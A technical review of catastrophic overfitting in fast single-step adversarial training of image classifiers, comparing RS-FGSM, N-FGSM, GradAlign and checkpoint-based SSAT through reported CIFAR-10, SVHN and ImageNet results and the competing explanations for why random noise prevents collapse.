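# Preventing catastrophic overfitting by changing the training attack through noise, clipping, step size and starting point

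## Single-step adversarial training and how it collapses

Adversarial training trains neural networks to be robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. For an image classifier, the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. For every batch, the training program first attacks the current network by altering the images, then updates the network's weights on the altered images.

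Single-step adversarial training builds each attack from one gradient computation instead of many, so it needs several times less computation. But partway through a run that seems to be going well, the network can lose nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks within about one epoch (one pass through the training images), while still resisting the weak attack used in training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure catastrophic overfitting, which this report also calls collapse.

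### The training objective and its cost

A budget, written ε, caps how far an attacker may change any one pixel value. The attacker may change all of them, each up to the cap. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes on which most of this research runs, the usual budget is 8/255: pixel values go from 0 to 255, and each may move by at most 8. Write x for an image, y for its label, δ for the perturbation, f for the network with weights θ, and ℓ for the loss. Adversarial training then tries to solve

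min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

where |δ| ≤ ε applies to every pixel value separately. The inner maximum is the worst perturbation the budget allows for each image, and the outer minimum is over weights that keep the loss low even there. Solving the inner problem exactly is NP-hard, so training programs approximate it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the approximation that needs the least computation. It computes the input gradient (the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value) once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that if the input gradient is the same everywhere within the budget, the loss is linear there and FGSM finds the worst perturbation. The more the loss curves, the less reliable a single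 gradient at the starting point is for finding that perturbation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) accounts for curvature in the loss by taking several smaller steps. After each step, it clips any pixel change that exceeds the budget back to the budget and recomputes the gradient. PGD-7 takes seven steps.

Each attack step takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update takes one more of each. An FGSM batch therefore needs two rounds and a PGD-7 batch eight, a ratio of four. Wong and colleagues measured a similar ratio, with 25 seconds per epoch for FGSM and 105 for PGD-7. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplemented more than twenty fast methods in one codebase, where 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 took 1,996 seconds with FGSM and 6,954 with PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger and harder image set, FGSM took a little over two hours and PGD nearly eight.

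### Measuring robustness

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing this exactly is feasible only for very small networks. Wong and colleagues computed it for a network trained on handwritten digits and got 96.8%, slightly below the 97.5% they had estimated using a PGD attack.

For anything larger, researchers run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This count gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack that fails on an image may have missed a perturbation that works. The bound can be tight, as with the digits, or too loose to be useful, depending on the attack.

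Researchers usually measure robustness with two attacks. PGD-50-10 takes 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and an image counts as robust only if all ten attempts fail. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD with different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the network's decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random patches and uses no gradients. Croce and Hein combined them because some classifiers defeat one of these attacks almost completely, but at least one of the four always works well. The attacks also succeed on different images, so a network's accuracy is lower against all four together than against any one alone.

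### What happens in a collapse

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reran plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 to observe a collapse closely. Accuracy against PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch, while the network still classified FGSM images correctly. Across three random seeds, the collapse happened between epochs 19 and 21 of a planned 100.

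Saving the weights every 25 batches showed that the fall itself took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, PGD-10 accuracy dropped from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images, rose from 73% to 80%. Someone watching only the usual training logs would have thought the run was improving. (Pan's explanation is that the weights drift in a direction to which the training loss is almost insensitive.)

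Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded the same pattern six years earlier. Around epoch 23 of their run, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

They also compared the input gradient at an image with the input gradient at a random point nearby. Before the collapse the two were almost parallel, with an average cosine of 0.95, but within an epoch the cosine fell to 0.05. So the loss was no longer roughly linear within the budget, and FGSM depends on that linearity. Their proposed remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss that keeps nearby input gradients aligned, and it makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM.

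Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced a collapse even in a shallow network, with one convolutional layer and four filters. They traced it to a single filter that had become an edge detector of a kind known to amplify pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero brought the gradient cosine back up from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not attribute the collapse to particular filters.

High accuracy against FGSM can mean either that the network resists perturbations or that its gradient no longer points towards the harmful ones. The second case is called gradient masking, and *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Jana and colleagues, 2020) gives it as the reason FGSM stops working as an attack.

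In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many lengths. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had become robust at the distances the training attack reached but fragile at shorter ones. Consistent with this, Wong and colleagues found that PGD perturbations of a collapsed network tended to lie between zero and the budget, whereas those of a healthy network lay near the budget's edge.

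A collapsed network can look robust even when tested with a weak multi-step attack. In Pan's run, accuracy against PGD with three small steps rose to 86% after the collapse, but the network failed against PGD-10.

The sign of a collapse is a sudden gap between FGSM accuracy and accuracy against a strong attack. Pan gives a rule for detecting this in a training log. A run has collapsed if PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images drops by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three epochs, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%.

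Robust overfitting is a different, slower problem that also affects PGD training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD for 200 epochs. Its error on attacked test images fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while its error on attacked training images kept falling.

The attack in that case was the same in training and testing, and the network generalised worse and worse. A collapse, by contrast, shows up on the training images themselves when they are attacked with PGD. Generalisation can also worsen without a collapse. Rice and colleagues trained one single-step run that never collapsed, and its robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

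### RS-FGSM and the general single-step formula

Wong and colleagues proposed a very small change to FGSM. Their version, now usually called RS-FGSM, first adds random noise to the image, drawn uniformly for each pixel from within the budget. It computes the input gradient at that noisy image, takes one step, and clips the total to the budget. de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, write this and most other single-step attacks as one formula:

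δ = ψ( η + α · sign(input gradient at x + η) )

Here η is the initialization, the perturbation added to the image before computing the gradient. The step size is α, and ψ either clips its input or leaves it unchanged. Plain FGSM uses η = 0, α = ε and no clipping. RS-FGSM uses uniform noise for η, applies clipping, and has a recommended step size of α = 1.25ε, which is 10/255 for the usual budget.

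Clipping can undo part of the gradient step, depending on the noise. Suppose that, in units of 1/255, the budget is 8, the noise at one pixel is +6 and the gradient step is +10. The sum is 16, which clipping cuts to 8. The noise had already moved the pixel by 6, so the gradient step moves it by only 2 more. With noise of −6, the sum would be +4, which is within the budget, so the gradient step would move the pixel by the full 10. Averaged over all possible noise values, the step moves a pixel by a little under 7.

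The change appeared to solve the problem. Under PGD-50-10 at 8/255, Wong and colleagues' plain FGSM network scored 0%. Random noise with a step of 8/255 raised that to 44%, and lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it to 46%, after twelve minutes of training on one graphics card. This matched the 45.8% reported in the original work on PGD training, and the paper concluded that the faster method was as effective as the slower one. That conclusion was somewhat generous, because PGD-7 reached 50.7% when Wong and colleagues gave it the same modern training tricks, though it needed 69 minutes. RS-FGSM still achieved most of PGD's robustness in under a fifth of the time, which is a very good tradeoff if training does not collapse.

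Why the noise helps is still in dispute. Where it stops helping is better documented.

### Where RS-FGSM breaks down

Training is sensitive to the step size. In Wong and colleagues' tests, training collapsed with steps longer than 11/255, and a step of 16/255 gave 0% accuracy, the same as training without noise.

Larger budgets do the same. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255 and found that the random start extended the working range of FGSM from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255 accuracy was zero. Stopping the run just before the collapse rescues something, but not much: at 16/255 it left RS-FGSM at 22%, against 31% for PGD-10. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, de Jorge and colleagues found that RS-FGSM already fails at 6/255. (They also list 8/255 on CIFAR-10 among its failures, yet report 46% accuracy for that very setting, so the limit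 there is more likely just above the usual budget.)

Near the limit, the outcome seems to depend on details that nobody controls well. On ImageNet at 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that RS-FGSM collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse, with robust accuracy of 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.5% for RS-FGSM. ImageNet runs take a lot of compute, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat theirs over several seeds, so neither result is strong evidence on its own.

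Longer training can lead to collapse even at the standard budget. The 2020 success used a 30-epoch schedule. Li and colleagues ran RS-FGSM with 25 random seeds on a 100-epoch schedule of the kind that suits PGD, and every run collapsed by epoch 70. Rice and colleagues also saw a collapse on a long schedule and had to reduce the step size from 10/255 to 7/255 to avoid it.

The evidence on wider networks is more indirect. De Jorge and colleagues repeated their experiments on WideResNet28-10, which is much wider than the usual ResNet-18, and had to retune methods that hold up better than RS-FGSM on the smaller network. GradAlign needed a stronger penalty to prevent collapse on CIFAR-100, and they had to double the noise in their own method at the largest CIFAR-10 budget.

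In Pan and Yao's benchmark, RS-FGSM averaged 43.1% accuracy under AutoAttack over three seeds at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Most of the other methods had a standard deviation of half a point or less. These scores come from the best checkpoint saved during each run, which is why plain FGSM scores as high as 37.3%. That score does not describe the network left at the end of a collapsed run.

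### What the later fixes change

Most of the methods that followed keep the single gradient step and alter one or two parts of the formula.

| Part of the formula | In RS-FGSM | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization η | Uniform noise within the budget | N-FGSM draws noise from a wider range; FGSM-PGI starts from perturbations saved earlier in training |
| Step size α | One fixed value, 1.25ε | Kim, Lee and Lee search for the shortest step that fools the network; ATAS gives each image its own step; SORA sets the step from the curvature of the loss |
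| Sign of the input gradient | Every entry, from one gradient | ZeroGrad drops the smallest entries; MultiGrad compares gradients from several noisy copies of the image |
| Clipping ψ | Cuts the total to the budget | N-FGSM leaves it out |

Another group of fixes monitors training and can leave the formula unchanged. These methods test the network with PGD from time to time. When accuracy drops, they stop training, switch to PGD for a few batches, or reset the weights to a running average of their earlier values.

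## N-FGSM, with more noise and no clipping

N-FGSM, short for Noise-FGSM, differs from RS-FGSM by drawing the random noise from a range wider than the budget and not clipping the result. Both changes produce training images outside the budget that the test attacks must respect. De Jorge and colleagues proposed N-FGSM for the budgets at which RS-FGSM collapses, as an alternative to GradAlign that needs no more computation than plain FGSM.

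### The algorithm

For each batch, the training program takes five steps:

1. Draw a number η for every pixel value, uniformly between −k and k. The default is k = 2ε.
2. Add η to the image.
3. Compute the input gradient at this noisy image.
4. Move every pixel value a further α in the direction of the gradient's sign. The default is α = ε.
5. Compute the loss on the resulting image, with its original label, and update the weights.

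The network therefore trains on

x + η + α · sign(input gradient at x + η)

which is the general single-step formula with wide noise and no clipping. Adding the noise costs almost nothing, so a batch takes about as long as it does with FGSM.

In RS-FGSM, the noise is part of the attack, so the noise and the gradient step must together fit within the budget of 8/255. De Jorge and colleagues instead treat the noise as data augmentation, like the random flips and crops that image classifiers usually train on. An attack on a flipped image is measured from the flipped image, and they likewise measure the attack's budget from the noisy image. A step of length ε cannot exceed that budget, so no clipping is needed and the width of the noise can be chosen freely.

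Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, reached almost the same method by simplifying GradAlign, which compares the input gradients at an image and at a noisy copy. They first compared the network's outputs on attacked versions of both instead, which took about half the training time. Then they dropped the comparison and trained only on the attacked noisy copy, and training still did not collapse. Their method, NoiseAug, clips the gradient step to the budget but does not clip the noise, which reaches 3ε, so it is N-FGSM with k = 3ε.

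### How large the perturbations get

With a budget of 8, in units of 1/255, the default noise magnitude is 16 and the step is 8. The noise changes each pixel by between −16 and 16. If the sign of the gradient at a pixel does not depend on the noise there, a step with a positive sign shifts this range to between −8 and 24, half of which lies above 8. Negative signs give the mirror image, so half of all pixel values end up outside the budget. The largest possible change is 24, three times the budget.

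N-FGSM's root-mean-square change per pixel value is √(k²/3 + α²), or about 12.2, compared with 8 for plain FGSM. For RS-FGSM with its recommended step of 10, it is √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/6ε), or about 7.1. With default settings, N-FGSM's perturbations are therefore about 50% longer than FGSM's, and RS-FGSM's are the shortest of the three at any budget.

With the same numbers, clipping after adding wide noise weakens the gradient step. Suppose the noise at a pixel is +12 and the gradient step is +8. Clipping cuts their sum from 20 to 8, but it would also have cut the noise alone to 8, so the gradient step contributes nothing. Where the gradient step is +8, on average half of the perturbations end at exactly 8 after clipping and the other half spread evenly between −8 and 8. Clipping therefore reduces the gradient step's average contribution from 8 to 4. When de Jorge and colleagues measured this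 during training, they found that clipping made the perturbations more like pure noise.

### Clipping, noise and step size

De Jorge and colleagues trained networks at 8/255 with and without clipping. Clipping lowered robust accuracy, and the loss grew as the noise widened.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, had already removed the clipping from RS-FGSM while keeping the noise inside the budget. With a step of ε, accuracy against PGD-50-10 rose from 43.6% to 47.6% at each run's best checkpoint, averaged over five seeds. Clean accuracy fell from 86.4% to 82.7%. The largest budget that did not lead to collapse rose from 8/255 to 11/255, which is still not enough for training at 16/255.

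Niu and colleagues added a random start inside the clipped attack, on top of NoiseAug's wide noise. Noise inside the clipped attack uses up part of the perturbation budget, which weakens the attack. Robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 48.2% to 46.4%, and clean accuracy rose from 80.5% to 82.4%.

To separate the noise from the step size, de Jorge and colleagues varied both at 8/255. The table gives accuracy against PGD-50-10, in percent.

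| Noise magnitude k | Step α = 0.75ε | Step α = ε | Step α = 1.25ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5ε | 44.1 | 47.9 | 0.0 |
| ε | 44.4 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| 2ε | 44.4 | 48.1 | 49.8 |

A longer step raises robust accuracy until training collapses. With noise of size k = ε, a step of 1.25ε gives 49.7% robust accuracy, but a step of 1.5ε gives zero. At this budget, more noise hardly changes robust accuracy except where it prevents a collapse, so its use is to allow longer steps.

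With k = 2ε, increasing the step from ε to 1.25ε raises robust accuracy by 1.7 points but lowers clean accuracy by 4.1 points, so de Jorge and colleagues kept α = ε as the default. Noise lowers clean accuracy much less than an adversarial step of similar size.

At the usual budget, noise of half the budget was enough for the default step. The wider default matters at larger budgets. At 16/255, Niu and colleagues got 16.4% robust accuracy with k = ε. The standard deviation over five seeds was 13.4 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed. Robust accuracy was 28.3% with k = 2ε, 29.4% with 3ε and 28.6% with 4ε. Noise equal to the budget can also fail on smaller problems. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a control experiment on CIFAR-10 with k = ε, an FGSM step and no clipping, in which one of three runs collapsed even with an added penalty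 on the network's outputs.

The shape of the noise does not seem to matter. When De Jorge and colleagues replaced the uniform noise with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, every robust accuracy in the table changed by less than a quarter of a percentage point. They also tested the noise and the gradient step separately. Training on noise alone gave some robustness against small perturbation budgets but little against large ones. Training on the gradient step alone is plain FGSM, which collapsed at 8/255 even with longer steps.

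N-FGSM trains on larger perturbations than its rivals, but this alone does not seem to explain its better results. De Jorge and colleagues tested this by training each method with budgets of 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 and attacking all the networks at 8/255. RS-FGSM's accuracy under attack fell from 46.1% to zero when its training budget rose from 8/255 to 12/255. A larger training budget raised GradAlign's accuracy under attack from 48.1% to 50.6%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 81.9% to 73.3%. MultiGrad also gained accuracy under attack and lost clean accuracy at 12/255, then collapsed at 16/255. The other rivals gained nothing.

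N-FGSM responded to a larger training budget much as GradAlign did, reaching 50.2% robust and 71.5% clean accuracy at 12/255. With or without the extra noise, increasing the training budget improves robustness somewhat but greatly reduces clean accuracy. It does not reproduce N-FGSM's results at its default settings, where clean accuracy stays at 80.6%.

### Results across budgets

In their main experiments, De Jorge and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and for 15 epochs on SVHN, with three seeds for each setting. They attacked each network with the same perturbation budget used to train it. The table shows the percent accuracy against PGD-50-10 at the end of training.

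| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-100, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 46.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GradAlign | 48.1 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 43.9 | 23.6 |
| N-FGSM | 48.1 | 27.7 | 26.5 | 14.3 | 45.6 | 26.1 |
| PGD-2 | 49.6 | 9.6 | 27.4 | 4.8 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| PGD-10 | 51.3 | 32.2 | 28.6 | 16.6 | 54.0 | 37.7 |

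At small budgets, the choice of method makes little difference. On CIFAR-10 at 6/255, plain FGSM reached 56.3% robust accuracy and N-FGSM 56.6%. N-FGSM avoided the collapse that plain FGSM suffered at larger budgets. It also matched or slightly beat GradAlign in robust accuracy, usually with slightly lower clean accuracy. AutoAttack gave the same ranking on CIFAR-10, with 30.5% for N-FGSM and 28.7% for GradAlign at 12/255, so the result does not depend on testing with PGD.

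N-FGSM's larger advantage over GradAlign is speed. It is about three times as fast, based on the figure Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave for GradAlign. Niu and colleagues found a ratio nearer to four, with GradAlign taking about eight times as long as training without attacks and NoiseAug about twice as long. Their accuracy results are also a useful replication, with NoiseAug beating GradAlign by 1.0 point at 8/255 and by 2.4 points at 16/255 over five seeds on CIFAR-10.

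PGD-2 beat N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 by about a point and a half at both 8/255 and 12/255, but it needs three forward and backward passes per batch instead of two. It also collapsed in some CIFAR-10 runs at 14/255 and 16/255, and on SVHN it started to fail at 8/255. Someone training at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget could reasonably accept 50% more computation for PGD-2, but N-FGSM is safer at larger budgets.

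PGD-10 was still clearly more robust than N-FGSM, with about the same clean accuracy. Its lead was 3.2 points at 8/255 and 4.5 at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and 8.3 points at 8/255 and 11.5 at 12/255 on SVHN. On CIFAR-100 it was only about two points at either budget. De Jorge and colleagues say PGD-10 takes ten times as much computation, but that figure covers only the attack. With the weight update included, PGD-10 takes eleven passes per batch and N-FGSM takes two, so the ratio is 5.5.

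N-FGSM also did not collapse at 20/255 or 24/255, which are beyond the usual range of budgets, but at 24/255 the network classified only 40% of unaltered images and 15% of attacked ones correctly. With VGG-16, a convolutional network of a different design, plain FGSM tolerated slightly larger budgets than with ResNet-18 but collapsed at 10/255. N-FGSM still reached 25.7% accuracy on attacked images at 16/255.

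### Longer training and added penalties

RS-FGSM often fails on long schedules, so de Jorge and colleagues also tested N-FGSM on the longer schedule that Rice and colleagues had recommended for PGD. N-FGSM did not collapse at 8/255, but it overfitted gradually, as PGD training does. Its robust accuracy fell from 48.5% at the best checkpoint to 36.6% at the end. GradAlign collapsed with its default penalty of 0.2, and finished at 36.2% when they raised the penalty to 0.632. N-FGSM had reached 48.1% on the short schedule without any need to pick a checkpoint, so the extra training brought little benefit.

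N-FGSM can also replace the attack inside other methods. GAT and NuAT are single-step methods that add a penalty to the training loss, and both normally start from a form of random noise inside the budget. At 16/255, GAT had 1.3% robust accuracy and NuAT had 3.3%. With N-FGSM's perturbations, they reached 27.9% and 29.2%. At 8/255, where neither had collapsed, the change raised the robust accuracy of each by about a point. The penalties also improved N-FGSM's robust accuracy. At 8/255, GAT's penalty raised it by 3.7 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points.

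### ImageNet

The ImageNet results are less convincing. This table gives accuracy against PGD-50-10, in percent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.2 (54.7) | 25.9 (48.5) | 0.1 (48.6) |
| RS-FGSM | 36.9 (56.3) | 25.1 (50.8) | 16.5 (47.7) |
| N-FGSM | 38.1 (54.4) | 26.3 (47.6) | 17.1 (47.7) |

N-FGSM has the highest robust accuracy at the two larger budgets, but by less than a point, and de Jorge and colleagues do not report how much the results vary across seeds. At these budgets they also trained N-FGSM with a different learning-rate schedule, which they had found by accident while debugging. The schedule improved N-FGSM, and they report that it did not help the other two methods.

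More importantly, these runs did not use the default settings. The noise was no wider than the budget, and at the 6/255 budget the gradient step was only 4/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 4/255 had not collapsed at the smaller budget, so the short step might have been enough to prevent a collapse at 6/255 without any noise. The table shows that N-FGSM can train an ImageNet classifier, but it is weak evidence that wide noise kept the training stable.

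### Where the default settings failed

On ResNet-18, k = 2ε and α = ε worked in every experiment on the three smaller datasets except SVHN at 12/255, where de Jorge and colleagues raised the noise to 3ε.

WideResNet28-10 was harder to train with N-FGSM. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, doubling the noise to k = 4ε gave 25.0% robust accuracy, slightly below GradAlign's 26.3%. On SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255, shortening the step to 8/255 worked better than adding noise, and gave 30.5% and 22.4% respectively.

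Overall, GradAlign was harder to tune than N-FGSM. Its penalty needs a different strength at each budget, and de Jorge and colleagues could not find a competitive setting for WideResNet on SVHN at budgets of 6/255 and above, where many runs ended with a network that gave nearly the same output for every image. N-FGSM's default settings transfer better, but they fail at large budgets. More noise fixed two of these failures and a shorter step fixed two others, but there is no rule for predicting which change a new dataset will need.

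### What the random noise does

Researchers agree that random noise can delay or prevent a collapse, but they disagree about why. Wong and colleagues suggested that the network overfits to the narrow set of perturbations that plain FGSM produces. Plain FGSM changes every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε, so its perturbations all sit at the corners of the permitted region. A random start spreads them through the interior.

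Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD-10 but forcing every finished perturbation into a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10, so corners do no harm if the attack finds good ones. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested the same idea with a version of RS-FGSM whose noise was always +ε or −ε, so that the finished perturbations took only a few distinct values. At 8/255 its best robust accuracy was 42.7%, the same as that of ordinary RS-FGSM, and together the two results undermine most of the original explanation.

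Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed another explanation for why the random start helps. In RS-FGSM, clipping shortens the average perturbation, to about 7.1 instead of 8 in the calculation above. The error of a linear approximation grows with the square of the distance, so a single gradient is more reliable for a shorter perturbation. If this is all the random start does, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should perform just as well. It reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for RS-FGSM and 36.4% for FGSM with the full step. They concluded that randomness is not important in itself.

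That comparison used early stopping for all three methods, so it could not show which runs would have collapsed later. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained plain FGSM to the end on a different learning-rate schedule. A step of 5/255 gave 36.4%, but steps of 6/255 and 7/255 both ended below 0.2%. RS-FGSM with a step of 8/255 did not collapse on that schedule, even though its root-mean-square perturbation is about 6.5/255 by the formula, which is longer than the 6/255 at which plain FGSM collapsed.

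They also stretched RS-FGSM's perturbations to the length of FGSM's. Training with an original step of 0.75ε did not collapse and finished at 36.4%, while training with an original step of ε finished at 10.1%. The perturbations were equally long in both cases, but those from the smaller step, which avoided collapse, pointed more towards the random noise.

N-FGSM's perturbations are about 50% longer than those of plain FGSM, yet it keeps working at perturbation budgets where FGSM fails. De Jorge and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that noise helps by shrinking perturbations, and the result does rule out that view as a general explanation.

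A narrower version of the account fits the evidence better. FGSM relies on the loss being roughly linear between the point where it computes the gradient and the point where the step ends. N-FGSM adds its noise before computing the gradient, so only the length of the step should matter. This explains why longer steps cause collapse at a fixed noise level, and why shortening the step prevented collapse in the WideResNet on SVHN. But N-FGSM's default step is ε, the same as plain FGSM's. Step length therefore cannot explain why FGSM collapses at 8/255 and N-FGSM does not, so the noise must also change the trained network.

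Training with noise most likely keeps the loss closer to linear. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image after training at a perturbation budget where FGSM and RS-FGSM had collapsed. The loss surface was heavily distorted for those two methods and almost linear for N-FGSM and GradAlign. Niu and colleagues found that training with noise raised the cosine similarity between the input gradients at an image and at a nearby noisy point.

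Niu and colleagues also tried three other kinds of augmentation: Cutout, which blanks out part of an image; Mixup, which blends two images; and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. None raised the cosine, and all three left robust accuracy at zero in a setting where NoiseAug reached 29.4%. Describing the noise as data augmentation justifies leaving out the clipping, but the noise does not prevent the collapse by adding variety to the training images.

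Niu and colleagues' explanation is that a network trained on noisy images learns to be less sensitive to noise. This fits Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that the collapse in their four-filter network came from a single filter that amplified noise. When Niu and colleagues repeated that experiment with NoiseAug, no such filter appeared. The mechanism is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition, and the measurements cannot fully separate cause from effect because a collapse itself destroys local linearity.

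The attack also has to take its step from the point where it computed the gradient, as N-FGSM does. RS-FGSM uses the same noise twice, once to choose the point at which to compute the gradient and once as the start of the perturbation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that training failed if they removed either use. When they used different noise for each, training collapsed earlier the more the two noise patterns differed.

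In 2020, Li and colleagues gave a different account of RS-FGSM. They argued that it does collapse repeatedly, but recovers within a few batches because a random start sometimes produces a useful gradient again. In support, they showed that plain FGSM stays robust if the program switches to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse begins. Their account may well fit RS-FGSM, but it does not seem to fit N-FGSM. The accuracy curves for N-FGSM on the long schedule showed no collapse, although a dip lasting only a few batches could fall between two measurements.

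Andriushchenko and Flammarion may still have been right that randomness itself is unnecessary. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, gave each training image one noise pattern and kept it for the whole run. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 45.2%, against 45.4% with fresh noise at every step. Blanking out the same 40% of each image's pixels throughout training also prevented collapse, and gave 47.2%. So the noise doesn't have to change at each step, as long as it moves the starting point away from the original image. But RS-FGSM with fresh noise also avoided collapse on their 110-epoch schedule, so the test was easy and doesn't show whether a fixed pattern would be enough at 16/255.

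## Kim, Lee and Lee's search for the shortest step that fools the model

N-FGSM prevents collapse by changing the noise. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2020) kept RS-FGSM's noise and instead changed the length of each image's final perturbation separately. Later papers call their method SSAT, for stable single-step adversarial training, or FGSM-CKPT.

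### Right at the full distance, wrong on the way there

In a healthy network, the loss rises along the FGSM step, so the full step increases it the most. A collapsed network resists the full step but can fail at shorter ones, as Teymourian and colleagues' test showed. Kim and colleagues call this decision boundary distortion, and in their plots the loss peaks partway along the step and falls before the end.

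Kim, Lee and Lee blame catastrophic overfitting on the training attack, which always uses the full step, so the training loss does not penalise errors at shorter distances. To show this happening, they plotted the loss around one training image, a dog, before and after the network trained on a single batch. After that batch, the network still recognised the dog at the full step but misclassified it over a range of shorter steps, and this range grew with further training.

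To measure distortion, take the set N of images that the network classifies correctly both unaltered and at the full FGSM step. Distortion is the share of N for which

f(x + k · ε · sign(input gradient at x)) ≠ y for some k between 0 and 1

Kim and colleagues tested 100 values of k per image. In a 200-epoch RS-FGSM run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, distortion appeared and PGD-7 accuracy on the training images fell in epoch 22. The network recovered around epoch 45, when the distortion disappeared, and collapsed permanently around epoch 72. PGD-2 training showed no distortion.

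The match in timing is weak evidence for a cause, because a network that resists FGSM but not PGD must fail somewhere else within the budget. The more useful finding is that it fails along the same line that FGSM follows, which suggests that the step's direction is still good and only its length is wrong. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found the same pattern in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, using FGSM perturbations at 20%, 60% and 100% of full length. Longer perturbations did more harm until the collapse, after which shorter ones did.

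Kim and colleagues also compared the actual rise in the loss with the rise expected if the loss were linear. For a full FGSM step, the expected rise is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's components. After the collapse, the average rise was smaller than expected, which agrees with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that the loss stops being linear.

Zero distortion does not guarantee robustness, however. On Tiny ImageNet, GradAlign with its default penalty collapsed at epoch 67. By epoch 89 its distortion was back to zero, but its PGD-7 accuracy was still close to zero. The likely reason is that distortion counts only images the network still classifies correctly after the full step, and there were hardly any. In the final test scores in Kim and colleagues' first preprint, the network classified only 3.8% of images correctly even under FGSM.

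### The algorithm

For each image, SSAT computes one gradient and then tests c evenly spaced points, called checkpoints, along the resulting perturbation:

1. Compute the RS-FGSM perturbation δ with its usual step size, and note whether the network classifies the noisy image correctly.
2. Run the network on x + δ/c, x + 2δ/c, and so on up to x + δ.
3. Train on the first of these points that the network gets wrong.

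If the network classifies every checkpoint correctly, the program trains it on the fully perturbed image, x + δ. If the network already misclassified the noisy image, the program trains it on the unaltered image.

The paper's text explicitly calls for the full perturbation when no checkpoint fails, but the pseudocode contradicts it. The pseudocode takes the smaller of 1 and the number of the first failing checkpoint, then multiplies by δ/c. Read literally, it would never use more than 1/c of the perturbation. Replacing the 1 with c gives the behaviour the text describes. The pseudocode also omits RS-FGSM's clipping.

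Suppose there are three checkpoints and the full perturbation changes one pixel of a dog image by 8, in units of 1/255. The checkpoints then change it by 2.7, 5.3 and 8. The table shows four possible states of the network and the training image each would produce.

| State of the network | Noisy image | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8 | Pixel change used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely trained | cat | cat | cat | cat | 0 |
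| Partly trained | dog | dog | cat | cat | 5.3 |
| Robust on this image | dog | dog | dog | dog | 8 |
| Starting to collapse | dog | cat | dog | dog | 2.7 |

SSAT was designed for the case in the last row. RS-FGSM would train at 8, where the network is already right, and leave the error at 2.7 uncorrected, while SSAT trains on that error directly. But three checkpoints would miss an error confined to changes between 3 and 5, so the method depends on such ranges of error being wide enough to include a checkpoint or disappearing soon.

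### The added cost

RS-FGSM takes two forward and two backward passes per batch, and SSAT adds one forward pass for each of its c checkpoints. PGD-2 takes six passes in total. If all passes take equally long, SSAT with three checkpoints should take 75% longer than RS-FGSM and slightly longer than PGD-2.

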